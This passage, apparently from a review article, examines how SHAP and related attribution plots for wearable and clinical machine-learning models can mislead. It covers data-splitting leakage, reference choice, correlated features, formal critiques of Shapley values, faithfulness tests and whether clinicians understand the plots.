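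The number of dots also makes group findings look more certain than they are. Alve simulated studies in which the features had no connection to the outcome and each person contributed between 8 and 30 windows. A standard test that treated the windows as independent found an effect in 70–80% of the simulated studies, when it should have found one in about 5%. Recruiting more people did not help, because the test still treated each window as independent. Readers of a beeswarm plot can make the same mistake, as several thousand dots in a neat pattern may come from a few dozen people.

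*What the Sleeve Feels* (2026) shows how much results can vary between wearers of a real device, a textile sleeve that senses pressure and screens posture. When the researchers held out each of the 14 wearers in turn, the average F1 score was 0.770, but individual scores ranged from 0.666 to 0.887. This spread was about six times as wide as the uncertainty the researchers estimated by resampling single moments of data.

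### Comparing a patient with others or with themselves

Suppose a linear model adds 0.05 to its output for every beat per minute of heart rate, and a patient's heart rate is 65. The attribution depends on the reference:

| Reference | Reference heart rate | Attribution of a heart rate of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the group | 70 | 0.05 × (65 − 70) = −0.25 |
| This patient's usual value | 55 | 0.05 × (65 − 55) = +0.50 |

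The arrow is blue in one plot and red in the other because a heart rate of 65 is low for the group and high for this patient.

The patient's usual 55 is 15 beats below the group average, which contributes −0.75 to the attribution against the group. Today's reading is 10 beats above the usual, which contributes +0.50, for a total of −0.25. An attribution against the group therefore combines how this person differs from other people with how this record differs from the person's other records, but a force plot shows only the total.

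Heart rate differs widely between people. *Testing the Impact of Intensive, Longitudinal Sampling on Assessments of Statistical Power* found that heart rate varied more across its whole sample than within about 99% of the individuals in it. A change that is large for one person can therefore be small compared with the differences between people. Quer, Gouda and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intraindividual variability in daily resting heart rate*, studied two years of data from 92,457 wearers in the United States. They point out that clinicians rarely act on a heart rate unless it is far outside the normal range for the population, and argue that wearables can show what is normal for an individual.

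A personal reference also has drawbacks. If a patient's heart rate is always 95, its attribution is zero against the patient's own records but +1.25 against the group average of 70, so the personal plot would hide a lasting problem. A personal reference also assigns zero attribution to age, sex and any other trait that stays the same across the patient's records, and it needs enough earlier records to establish what is usual. It seems better for noticing a change, while a group reference seems better for judging whether someone is at high risk.

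A reference group of similar people, such as other older men for an older man, falls between these two. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), this choice moved much of the credit from age and sex to physical activity, because the man was active and men his age are less active than the population as a whole.

*OperatorSHAP* (2026), a paper on neural networks for physics problems, recommends reporting the reference together with the attributions. Papers on wearables would benefit from doing the same, because a reader who sees only the base value on a plot has to guess whose average it is.

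### Why a group ranking may not hold for one patient

The top feature for a group may matter little to one patient's prediction, as with the two stroke patients. In nonlinear models, even the direction of its effect can differ from person to person.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure how well their ranking held across the 16 watch wearers. For each feature, they divided the average across people by the standard deviation. This ratio was 0.9 to 1.0 for sleep score and REM sleep, which they call "exceptional consistency", and 0.1 to 0.2 for step count and distance. But a ratio of 1 means that the standard deviation is as large as the average, which isn't exceptional consistency. A ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 means that the standard deviation is five to ten times as large as the average. With 16 people, that is possible only if some of the values are positive and others negative. Step count must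 therefore have raised the forecasts for some people and lowered them for others, so its group average doesn't describe either set of people.

A group summary can hide differences between people even when no model is involved. In the study of heart rate at night, the median was about one beat per minute higher on weekend nights than on weekday nights. When the researchers sorted people into four equal groups by this difference, the top group had a median rise of 3.2 beats per minute and the bottom group a fall of 0.5. Some of that spread is noise, because sorting people by a noisy measurement always produces extremes. Still, it would be a mistake to tell every patient that weekends raise their heart rate.

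A less visible problem arises when a model learns from differences between people and a clinician reads the plot as showing changes within a person. Suppose Carl's heart rate is always around 55 and he is seldom stressed, while Dora's is always around 75 and she is often stressed. A model trained on data from both people will associate a high heart rate with stress. In its beeswarm plot, the red dots on the right are all Dora's and the blue dots on the left are all Carl's. A clinician might conclude from the plot that stress is likely when a patient's heart rate rises, but the data don't show what happens when either person's heart rate changes.

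Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, examined a model trained to estimate the severity of Parkinson's symptoms from age, sex and voice recordings. The recordings came from 42 people with the disease, who each made about 140 at home. Age had the largest mean absolute SHAP value, 0.81, compared with 0.45 for the most important voice measure. Age hardly changes during a few months of recordings, so it cannot show whether a patient is better or worse than last week, which is the purpose of home monitoring.

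A developer can separate the two kinds of difference by computing each person's average attribution for a feature and each record's deviation from that average. The averages show how the feature's contribution to the prediction differs between people, and the deviations show how it changes within one person. For Carl and Dora, the averages would be far apart and the deviations close to zero.

Researchers can also check whether a ranking depends on which people were in the sample. *Digital Gait Biomarkers for Parkinson's Disease* (2026) trained three kinds of neural network on foot-pressure signals from 166 people. The researchers repeated the training with five different divisions of the people and counted how often each feature was among the top 20% by Integrated Gradients, another method for computing attributions. They kept features that ranked this high in at least 20% of the runs. The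 idea is good, but the threshold is too low, because a feature that entered the top 20% by chance would pass it more often than not.

### When the model recognises the person

Group plots can also be affected when researchers test a model on people whose data were used to train it. The fingertip study's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.68 when its researchers tested the model on people left out of training. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) explain why in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, using four imaginary people. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records, all at that person's speed.

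In a subject-wise split, all of a person's records are either in the training data or in the test data. The model has to classify people who weren't in its training data, and gets about half the cases right. In a record-wise split, the researcher divides the records at random, so the training data usually includes other records from the people in the test data. The model can then learn that 0.4 belongs to a healthy person and 0.6 to a patient, and it reaches 100% accuracy by recognising the four people without learning anything about Parkinson's disease.

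A beeswarm plot of this model would look odd. Half the records come from patients, so the base value is 0.5. The records at 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second would all have an attribution of +0.5, and those at 0.4 and 1.0 an attribution of −0.5. The plot would show the model's behaviour correctly, but a clinician who took it as medical knowledge would conclude that speeding up from 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second is a sign of Parkinson's disease.

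The pattern is much harder to spot with dozens of features. *NeuroPriv* (2026) used brain-wave features from a wearable headset to identify which of 36 people a recording came from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.692, against 0.028 for guessing. The information about identity was spread over many features, so a plot may have no single row that reveals the problem.

Saeb and colleagues measured the effect on real data from 30 people who carried a phone during activities such as sitting, walking and climbing stairs. With record-wise splits, the model's error was about 2%, even when the data came from only two people. With subject-wise splits, the error was 27% for two people and fell to about 7% for thirty. They also reviewed 62 papers that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, of which 28 (45%) split by record. The median error was 5.6% in papers with record-wise splits and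 13% in the others, though the papers also differed in their tasks and data.

Datta and Miranda Soberanis kept the model the same and changed only how they split the data. For telling people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people by their voice, using 195 recordings from 32 people, the AUC was 0.892 with record-wise splits and 0.693 with subject-wise splits. For the home recordings, R², the share of the variation in symptom scores that the model explains, fell from 0.105 to −0.037, slightly worse than predicting the average score for everyone. The SHAP ranking with age at the top therefore comes from a model that could not estimate severity in new patients.

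A list of important features would not have revealed the problem either. In the voice study, Datta and Miranda Soberanis refitted the model on many resamples of the data and recorded which features it used. The same three voice measures ranked highest whether the data were split by record or by subject, although the AUC was near 0.9 with one split and near 0.7 with the other.

Recognising people may not explain the whole gap between the two splits. According to *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017), Max Little and colleagues replied to Saeb and colleagues that the model may be too crude to learn a pattern that holds for new people. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*, Little adds that subject-wise splitting leaves an important problem unsolved. Datta and Miranda Soberanis tested whether their model was too crude by trying a more flexible one. It closed some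 of the gap in the voice study (an AUC of 0.829, against 0.780 for the original model on the same splits) but did much worse on the home recordings.

A more direct test is to shuffle the diagnoses between people while keeping the same label on all of one person's records, so that the labels have nothing to do with disease. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* describes an earlier study in which classifiers still reached high accuracy after this shuffle, which they could only do by recognising people.

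Two of the three datasets in *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* show how confusing the resulting plots can be. The researchers first set aside 20% of the data for testing. They then repeated the evaluation, holding out one person at a time:

| Task | Accuracy on the 20% test set | Accuracy with each person held out |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, aerobic or anaerobic exercise | 0.962 | 0.715 |
| High or low exam score | 0.977 | 0.632 |
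| Mental effort or rest | 0.985 | 0.499 |

According to the paper, the 20% test set also contained only new people, which is hard to reconcile with the figures. A test group whose results were easy to predict could explain one such gap, but is unlikely to explain three.

In the exam data, each student has the same label throughout, with five students labelled high scorers and five low scorers. The paper concludes from the SHAP plots that high scorers have a stable bodily response and that low scorers fidget. With ten students, any habit that several low scorers happened to share would produce the same pattern. The model for mental effort did no better than chance on a new person, so its plots are a poor guide to what mental effort looks like in the next patient.

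Splitting by subject doesn't by itself make a model better, but it lets the researcher compute attributions for people the model has never seen.

### Six patients with six models

Training a separate model for each patient avoids the confusion between people, since all the training data come from one person, and makes the patient's own records the natural reference. Elbatanouny, Hussain and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Personalized prediction system for early prediction of freezing of gait*. Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which a person's feet suddenly seem stuck to the floor, often causing a fall.

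The researchers selected six patients from two public datasets. Three had worn a motion sensor on the ankle during walking tasks. The other three had turned on the spot for two minutes with a sensor on the lower leg. Each model sorted five-second windows into walking, freezing and "pre-freezing", the five seconds before an episode. The best model for most patients was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The features that the random forest found most useful differed from patient to patient:

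| Patient | Age | Years with Parkinson's | Freezing episodes | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 30 | 49 | Range of overall acceleration |
| 2 | 66 | 2 | 24 | How peaked the distribution of overall acceleration is |
| 3 | 68 | 18 | 14 | Highest acceleration along the x-axis |
| 4 | 84 | 18 | 7 | Variance of rotation around the y-axis |
| 5 | 69 | 1.5 | 10 | Range of acceleration along the x-axis |
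| 6 | 44 | 5 | 3 | Fastest rotation around the x-axis |

No feature ranked first for more than one patient. Some of this variation is expected because the two datasets used different sensors, positions and tasks, and rotation was available only for patients 4 to 6. But the top feature also differed among patients who did the same task with the same kind of sensor.

Elbatanouny and colleagues then made a SHAP summary of the pre-freezing class for each patient. Low variability of movement pushed predictions towards pre-freezing for patient 1, and low peaks of acceleration along the x-axis did so for patient 5. The researchers conclude that the SHAP summaries agree well with the random forest's own ranking of features. For patients 3 to 6, the two top-ten lists shared five to seven features. For patient 1, however, none of the five features that the researchers single out from the SHAP plot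 is in the random forest's top ten. This may be because the random forest's list covers all three classes and the SHAP plot covers only one.

Average accuracy was 98.67%, and the system would give a warning about 2.4 seconds before a freeze. These figures depend on how the researchers split the data, which was 80% of each patient's windows for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The windows overlapped, and in the densest version each one started half a second after the last, so neighbours shared 4.5 of their 5 seconds. The researchers don't report keeping each episode within a single set. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, the model was tested on near-copies of its training data.

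Saeb and colleagues accept personal models, but say that the training and test records should come from different times, because the model is meant to predict the same patient's future. The data would have allowed this at least partly. Patients 4 to 6 came from a dataset with three sessions a month apart, and patients 1 to 3 had two sessions each. Testing on a later session would show whether a model still works after the patient has gone home and come back.

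Accuracy also does not reflect how little freezing data some models had. Patient 6 had three episodes, which gave 19 freezing windows out of 1,178 in the densest version. The model's accuracy was 99.32%, but it found only 67% of the freezing windows in the test set, probably two out of three.

The force plots have a more serious problem. For patients 4 and 6, the paper describes the same window number, the same two leading features and the same values, 0.7567 and 2.164. Two people are very unlikely to match to four digits, so the researchers probably used one patient's plot twice. Yet the paper interprets the values as typical of older people with advanced walking problems in the 84-year-old, and as the quick signal changes and slight asymmetries of younger people who have kept their strength in the 44-year-old. This suggests that readers who know a patient's age and diagnosis can find a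 convincing medical explanation for almost any set of arrows.

According to the paper, the explanations enhance clinical trust. But no clinician used the plots in the study, and nobody asked the six patients' doctors whether the leading features matched what they saw when their patients froze.

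## Whether the plots report what the model does

The matching figures for patients 4 and 6 showed that a convincing medical story is poor evidence that the arrows are right. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is whether a clinician finds the explanation convincing, and from accuracy, which is whether the prediction is correct. A model that has learned to recognise people instead of disease can still have faithful plots. Readers can't tell whether a plot is faithful by looking at it, so researchers have to test for it, mostly in two ways.

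### Removing inputs and planting an answer

In the removal test mentioned earlier, researchers retrain the model without the top-ranked features. They can also run the model again without retraining it, after replacing the top-ranked inputs with neutral values such as the training average. If the explanation is faithful, the output should change more than when they replace the same number of randomly chosen inputs.

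Tempel, Adde and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP*, ran such a test on a model that looks for signs of cerebral palsy in babies. The data were 557 videos of infants lying on their backs, not wearable recordings. Software had tracked 29 points on each body, and SHAP ranked the points. Instead of changing the video data, the researchers reduced the weight that the neural network gives to a point almost to zero. They then measured sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model still caught:

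| Points masked | Sensitivity after masking SHAP's top points | Sensitivity after masking random points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| 1 | 0.638 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.515 | 0.696 |
| 10 | 0.372 | 0.612 |

SHAP clearly found points that matter more than random ones. But masking a single random point reduced sensitivity by 0.216, and masking nine more reduced it by only another 0.116. Much of the loss therefore came from disturbing the network at all, and without the random comparison almost any ranking would have looked good.

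The result was weaker for healthy babies. When the researchers masked the ten points that SHAP ranked highest for the healthy class, specificity (the share of healthy babies the model correctly classified) fell from 0.873 to 0.753. Masking ten random points lowered it to 0.804.

The other kind of test uses synthetic data, so the researcher knows where the informative pattern is. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made signals of 150 time points from random noise and hid one pattern in each, such as a pulse, a wave or a step up in level. The pattern was twice as strong in one class as in the other in some datasets, and lasted twice as long in others. They trained two kinds of neural network to tell the classes apart, and most of the networks were more than 90% accurate. They then checked whether the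 attributions were highest where they had hidden the pattern, and ran a removal test on the same attributions.

The two tests often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. The known-answer test scored explanations higher for the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of eight datasets, while the removal test scored them higher for the other class in six of eight. The correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across datasets and classes.

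A network may not need the whole pattern. It can recognise a step in level from the edges alone. An explanation that marks only the edges then does badly on the known-answer test, although it correctly shows what the network uses. The removal test measures what the network uses, but it relies on altered signals unlike those the network trained on, and the network may respond to them oddly.

Baer and colleagues used simple one-channel signals and three attribution methods other than SHAP, so their results don't apply directly to force plots. Force plots present the same difficulty, though, because nobody knows the right answer for a real wearable recording and researchers have to rely on removal tests. A good score on a removal test shows only that the model is sensitive to the highlighted inputs, which may not be where signs of the disease appear.

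### One heart rate, three features

Developers often turn one signal into several features that contain nearly the same information. When heart rate is steady over a 30-second window, for example, its minimum, mean and maximum are almost equal.

Suppose a model adds 0.03 to its output for every beat by which the mean heart rate exceeds 70, and ignores the minimum and the maximum. A different model gives each of the three features a third of that weight. For a steady heart rate of 80, with a reference of 70 for all three features, the ordinary (marginal) SHAP values are:

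| Model | Minimum | Mean | Maximum | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the mean | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | +0.15 |
| Uses all three equally | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.15 |

The two models agree on every steady window, but heart rate is at the top of one plot and skin conductance at the top of the other. Both plots are faithful, but a clinician reading down each list would get a different idea of what the system relies on. The data do little to favor either model in training, so retraining could swap one plot for the other.

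Conditional SHAP values instead fill in unknown features only from similar records. In a steady window, the minimum is then enough to fill in the mean. For the model that uses only the mean, this method therefore gives all three features +0.10, including the two that the model does not use.

Adding a copy of a feature can also change the credit given to the others. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this effect for conditional values in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. In the earlier fall example, stride variability received 0.30 and walking speed 0.20. If a second sensor records exactly the same walking speed, Kumar and colleagues' formula gives stride variability 0.33 and each copy of walking speed 0.083, or 0.17 together, even though the predictions are unchanged.

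*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) shows the splitting in real data. The 14 participants wore a wristband while lying down and while doing a stepping exercise. One of the study's models was a neural network that received the minimum, mean, maximum and standard deviation of each signal. For one window of stepping, SHAP gave 0.37 to minimum heart rate, 0.36 to mean heart rate and 0.33 to maximum heart rate. No other feature got more than 0.11.

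Correlated features interfere with removal tests too. When Kuschel and colleagues overwrote the highest-ranked feature, the predicted class flipped in 27.9% of windows. It flipped in 29.5% with two features overwritten and in 55.5% with three, about as often as guessing would produce. The remaining heart-rate features probably substituted for the missing ones until none was left. Removing only the top feature would have suggested that the model hardly depended on heart rate.

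One way to address this problem is grouped SHAP, which gives a set of related features a single share of the credit. In the fall example, if the software reveals both copies of walking speed together, the group gets its original 0.20, whereas adding up the two separate arrows afterwards gives only 0.17. *Using Explainable AI to Identify Disease-Relevant and Deep Brain Stimulation Treatment-Sensitive Gait* applied grouped SHAP to 35 measures of walking in people with Parkinson's disease, before and after surgery to implant a brain stimulator, and in healthy people of similar age. The variability and asymmetry of step width, the coordination between limbs, and a measure of forward and backward stability consistently ranked high. Five selected features separated patients from healthy people and moved towards healthy values after the treatment.

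That suggests the features are clinically meaningful, but it doesn't test whether the SHAP values accurately reflect how the classifier works. Grouping also requires somebody to decide which features belong together, and a single arrow for "heart rate" can't show that a high maximum pushed the prediction up while a low minimum pushed it down.

### The formal objections

Three groups of researchers argue that Shapley values are the wrong tool even when the software computes them exactly. Their premises differ enough to need separate answers.

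Kumar and colleagues first consider how to fill in unknown features. The marginal version can create impossible records, such as one with a minimum heart rate of 95 and a maximum of 80. No such record appeared in the training data, so the model's output is more or less arbitrary, and that output affects the arrows in the plot. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on real records but not on the artificial ones, which made the models look fair in the explanations. The conditional version avoids impossible records, but it credits features that the model ignores and requires modeling how all the features depend on each other.

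Both versions of SHAP have defenders. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, favour the marginal version because it never credits a feature that has no effect on the output. Others value the indirect credit that the conditional version gives, since it can expose a harmless-looking feature that is a proxy for a sensitive one. Researchers have also written software that fills in realistic values, or that uses knowledge of which features cause which others to divide the credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on how much the analyst knows. The two versions measure different things. The marginal version seems better for finding out what a model computes from its inputs, provided that the developer checks how much the explanation relies on impossible records.

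Kumar and colleagues also object to the way Shapley values divide joint effects. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero. If one is 0.1 and the other is 10, the output is 1 and each feature gets a credit of 0.5, although one value is a hundred times the other. The plot therefore doesn't show which feature is unusual, though the equal split can be defended as fair because the output would average zero if either value were unknown.

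Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva begin with logic instead of averages. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A prediction is explained by a set of feature values that guarantees it, whatever the other features are, and that contains nothing superfluous.
2. A feature is relevant if at least one such set includes it, and otherwise irrelevant.
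3. A measure of importance should give irrelevant features zero and never rank them above relevant ones.
4. Shapley values sometimes break this rule, so they mislead.

Their examples use yes-or-no features and treat all combinations as equally likely. One of them translates easily into an imaginary wearable alarm that sounds if the wearer is walking with an irregular stride or resting with a high heart rate. The alarm stays silent for someone who is walking with a regular stride and a high heart rate. Walking with a regular stride is enough to guarantee that, so heart rate is irrelevant.

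The Shapley values are −0.25 for walking, −0.375 for the regular stride and +0.125 for the high heart rate. Added to the base value of 0.5, they correctly give the output of 0. But a force plot would show a red arrow for the high heart rate, which played no part in the decision. Huang and Marques-Silva also found cases in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for yes-or-no functions with any number of features.

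The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the rule in step 3. Merrick and Taly interpret a Shapley value as part of the explanation for why the model gave this output rather than the reference output. In the alarm example, half of the reference records come from people at rest, for whom a high heart rate does sound the alarm. All of the +0.125 comes from orders in which the software reveals heart rate before it reveals that the person is walking. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) similarly argues that the calculation counts sets of features that it should leave out. The arrow correctly answers a question about averages, but it is misleading as an answer to whether heart rate mattered for this patient, which clinicians are more likely to ask. Huang and Marques-Silva propose listing every guaranteeing set and scoring features from that list instead, but they concede that this is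 hard to compute for complex models.

The objection with the most direct consequences for practice is about using arrows to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether the output would rise or fall if the feature rose. The proof assumes that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the base value, and that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets credit only for its own. SHAP meets both conditions. The proof also assumes that the reference data include values some distance from the patient's, and that the model is of a flexible kind, such as a reasonably large neural network.

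The proof works by bending the model far from the patient. Suppose the only feature is heart rate, the patient's is 80, and the reference is one person at 60 and one at 100:

| Model | Output at 60 | Output at 80 (the patient) | Output at 82 | Output at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rises near 80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Risk falls near 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Both base values are 0.30, so both plots show the same red arrow of +0.20. But a slightly faster heart rate raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other.

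The theorem is about the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for the models people train. The theorem does not apply to linear models. In the stroke study's linear model, a reader who knows whether the patient is above or below average on a feature can work out the direction of its effect from the arrow's colour. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ordinary networks by training ten on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tables (on wine and credit applications, for example) and three of them images. They used SHAP to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the record did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on the images. None of the data came from sensors,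 so it is unclear how badly SHAP would do on a typical wearable model.

SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average and is not meant to predict the effect of a change. The plots are therefore unsuited to the use that many papers propose for them, which is to suggest what to work on. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again instead. They estimate that reliably checking whether a model reacts to ten features changed together takes about 20,000 runs. For a single feature, their formula gives about five runs under the same assumptions, which is few enough to do for each patient.

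### Three explanations of the same thirty seconds

Kuschel and colleagues explained the same window of stepping in three ways. Over the 30 seconds, the person's heart rate climbed from 75 to 85 beats per minute, skin conductance rose from about 6 to more than 8 microsiemens, and skin temperature stayed near 34°C. All three approaches classified the window correctly, but they weighted the signals differently:

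| Model | Source of the weights | Heart rate | Skin conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network that reads the raw signals | Search for the components it needs | Level 0.35, variability 0.13 | Level 0.69 |
| Linear formula | The formula's own coefficients | Level 0.42 | Level 0.20 |
| Neural network that reads summary features | SHAP | Minimum 0.37, mean 0.36, maximum 0.33 | Maximum 0.11 |

The three approaches explain three different models, so their differing explanations don't necessarily contradict each other. One network may rely on skin conductance and the other on heart rate, in which case every row could be faithful to its model. The scales also differ, so 0.69 in one row isn't comparable with 0.37 in another. To show that explanation methods disagree, a researcher would have to apply them all to the same model.

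How the weights in the top row are computed is another reason for caution. The researchers split each signal into parts that a physiologist would recognise, such as the average heart rate or the slow changes in skin conductance, then shrank the parts as far as possible while keeping the network's output almost the same. If heart rate and skin conductance are each enough to recognise stepping, the search may keep mostly one of them and give the other a low weight, even though it is just as informative. Over the whole dataset, the average heart-rate level ranked first by this method, at 0.52, while skin conductance scored 0.14.

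The study's removal tests also mix differences between models with differences between explanations. In a second dataset, 37 patients with epilepsy wore the wristband in hospital, and the models had to detect seizures. Removing the top-ranked component flipped 9.7% of the predictions of the network that reads raw signals, against 36.1% for the SHAP approach. Kuschel and colleagues suggest that the raw-signal network relies on several components together. They may be right, in which case the difference is neither evidence against that network's explanation nor proof that SHAP is more faithful.

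### Faithful maps and wrong heart rates

It would be useful if an explanation that passes the tests of faithfulness also signalled a reliable prediction. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, Chen and Nordling (2026) looked for this link in models that estimate heart rate from video of a face, using the slight colour change that each pulse causes. The explanations were heatmaps of the face, made with methods other than SHAP.

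They scored each map in two ways. Skin coverage is the share of the highlighting that falls on facial skin, where the pulse is visible. The faithfulness score comes from a removal test in which the researchers blanked out eight groups of image regions one at a time. It is 1 if the more strongly highlighted groups always affected the output more, and −1 if the order was completely reversed. They trained a separate model for each recording condition and tested it on 12 people it had not seen. These are the results for four conditions, with the medians for the method that did best on the clearest recordings:

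| Condition | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Skin coverage | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still, medium light | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Reading aloud, medium light | 8.9 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Turning the head, medium light | 12.9 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Sitting still, dim light | 6.2 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

When people read aloud, the error more than quadrupled, but the maps were as faithful as before. In dim light the maps were much less faithful, although the error was smaller than when people read aloud or turned their heads.

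Within individual people, the link was weaker still. Chen and Nordling calculated 252 correlations, most of them between a map's scores and the model's accuracy on the same five-second clip. Of these, 186 were between −0.10 and +0.10, and 28 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. In one condition, the correlation between skin coverage and the quality of the pulse signal was −0.41 for all four explanation methods when clips from different people were pooled, but between −0.16 and +0.13 within people, so the pooled figure mostly reflected differences between faces.

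A heatmap can correctly show that the model used the cheek region when the cheeks gave a poor signal, so a clinician can't take a sensible-looking explanation as a sign that a particular reading is right. Judging whether the reading is right requires a separate estimate of uncertainty or signal quality.

### Models that are their own explanation

Some researchers conclude that it would be better to build a model people can read directly than to explain one after training. The explanation is then the model's own calculation, so it can't differ from what the model does.

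The linear formula in Kuschel and colleagues' study is a model of this kind. It takes the average of each physiological component, multiplies it by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The cost in accuracy was large:

| Task | Linear formula | Network on summary features, with SHAP | Network on raw signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying down or stepping | 81.1% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| Seizure or no seizure | 63.6% | 82.6% | 87.8% |

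Guessing would get about half the cases right in both tasks. For seizures, Kuschel and colleagues didn't interpret the linear formula, because they doubted that it had learned anything worth interpreting. The network that used summary features did far better, so much of the lost accuracy probably comes from the linear formula and the crude averages rather than from using readable features. A more careful set of features might narrow the gap.

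The study's own method, "inherently interpretable components", doesn't produce an interpretable model. The components are easy to understand, but the network that uses them is as opaque as before, and the weights come from a search after training. The method is as accurate as the raw-signal network, but it still needs to be tested for faithfulness.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Transparent Parkinson's Disease Screening* (Farfoura, Alkhatib and Tee, 2026) describes a network meant to be both interpretable and accurate. The network takes signals from force sensors under the feet and reduces them to 16 learned "concepts". It also calculates how relevant each concept is for each person, and bases its prediction on the concepts and their relevance scores. Its AUC was 0.916 (95% confidence interval 0.867 to 0.964), and four ordinary neural networks did not do significantly better. The researchers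 conclude that a network can be interpretable and still have competitive accuracy.

The researchers base their claim of "no cost" on overlapping confidence intervals, but an interval almost 0.1 wide can hide a real loss of several hundredths. Specificity was 0.671 (confidence interval 0.485 to 0.858), so the network wrongly flagged about a third of the healthy people.

The design also has an opaque step, because the concepts come out of a network with many layers and nobody specified what they should mean. Farfoura and colleagues matched the three most useful ones to irregular loading of the middle of the foot, variable step length and a difference in rhythm between the two sides, all known signs of Parkinson's disease. The relevance scores may be exactly what the model uses, but the label "variable step length" is a human interpretation. To test it, researchers could change only the step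 length in a recording and see whether that concept alone responds.

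## Whether clinicians understand the plots

A faithful plot helps clinicians only if they can make sense of it. Many papers report that clinicians understood an explanation, but researchers use "understood" to mean three different things, and a person can understand an explanation in one sense but not the others.

### Three things called understanding

Suppose a nurse looks at the force plot from the fall example, with its red arrows for stride variability and walking speed, and says that it is clear. Researchers record answers like hers with rating scales and interviews. Her answer describes her impression of the plot.

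A clinician may read the plot correctly. For example, she may know that the arrow for walking speed shows how much walking speed contributes to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, not how far the output would drop without it. Researchers can check this by asking questions that have a right answer.

A clinician may also understand the plots in the sense that she can predict what the model will do, which researchers test by forward simulation. Force plots make this test awkward because they show the prediction on the axis. The researcher therefore has to show her plots for several people, then give her only the measurements of someone new and ask what the model will predict.

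Someone who reads a plot correctly may still be unable to predict how the model will behave. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, point out that people stretch an explanation beyond the case it covers. A loan applicant who is told that she would get the loan with $14,000 in her account will probably assume that a larger sum would also do, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. A doctor might similarly want to know how a change in blood pressure would change a prediction. Such guesses work if the model behaves smoothly, but a random forest can reverse its decision after a small change, and the explanation does not show which kind of model produced it. The two heart-rate models are an extreme case, because their arrows are identical and their slopes are opposite, so training in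 reading the arrows would not help a clinician tell them apart.

Few researchers test understanding beyond asking people whether an explanation seems clear. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working medical model. Only 33 measured understanding, and 17 of those relied entirely on participants' self-reports. Two used questionnaires to ask how participants thought the model worked. One of the 82 studies explained stress levels estimated from wearable sensors, but it did not measure understanding.

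Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also distinguish understanding an explanation from understanding the model. In one study of cervical cancer diagnosis, most experts found the charts easy to read and could pick out the most influential features, but they did not come to understand the model.

### Three explanations of one patient's risk

Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 cardiovascular professionals (12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist) and found that clinicians can think an explanation is clear and still misread it. Each participant saw the same patient's predicted risk of decompensation with three explanations, after a short introduction to each. The data were seven laboratory values, because the patch meant to measure them continuously was still in development.

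A SHAP bar chart showed how much each value raised or lowered the risk. A table of counterfactual explanations listed three sets of altered values that would have lowered the risk. The remaining explanation was an anchor, an if-then rule that gives a few conditions under which the model produces a certain result. This one used cut-offs for two laboratory values and put the risk between 67% and 100%.

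Twelve participants liked the SHAP chart best, and 14 commented positively on how it helped them understand the prediction. Seven showed some confusion about it, so at least six found it both helpful and unclear. One cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is". Several others were unsure about the axis labels and units. After the interviewer explained them, most called the chart intuitive.

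The interviewers asked no questions with right answers, so the study cannot show how many people read the chart correctly. When asked what the explanation revealed about the accuracy of the prediction, nine participants made positive comments about the SHAP chart. This suggests that some misread it, since attributions contain no information about accuracy.

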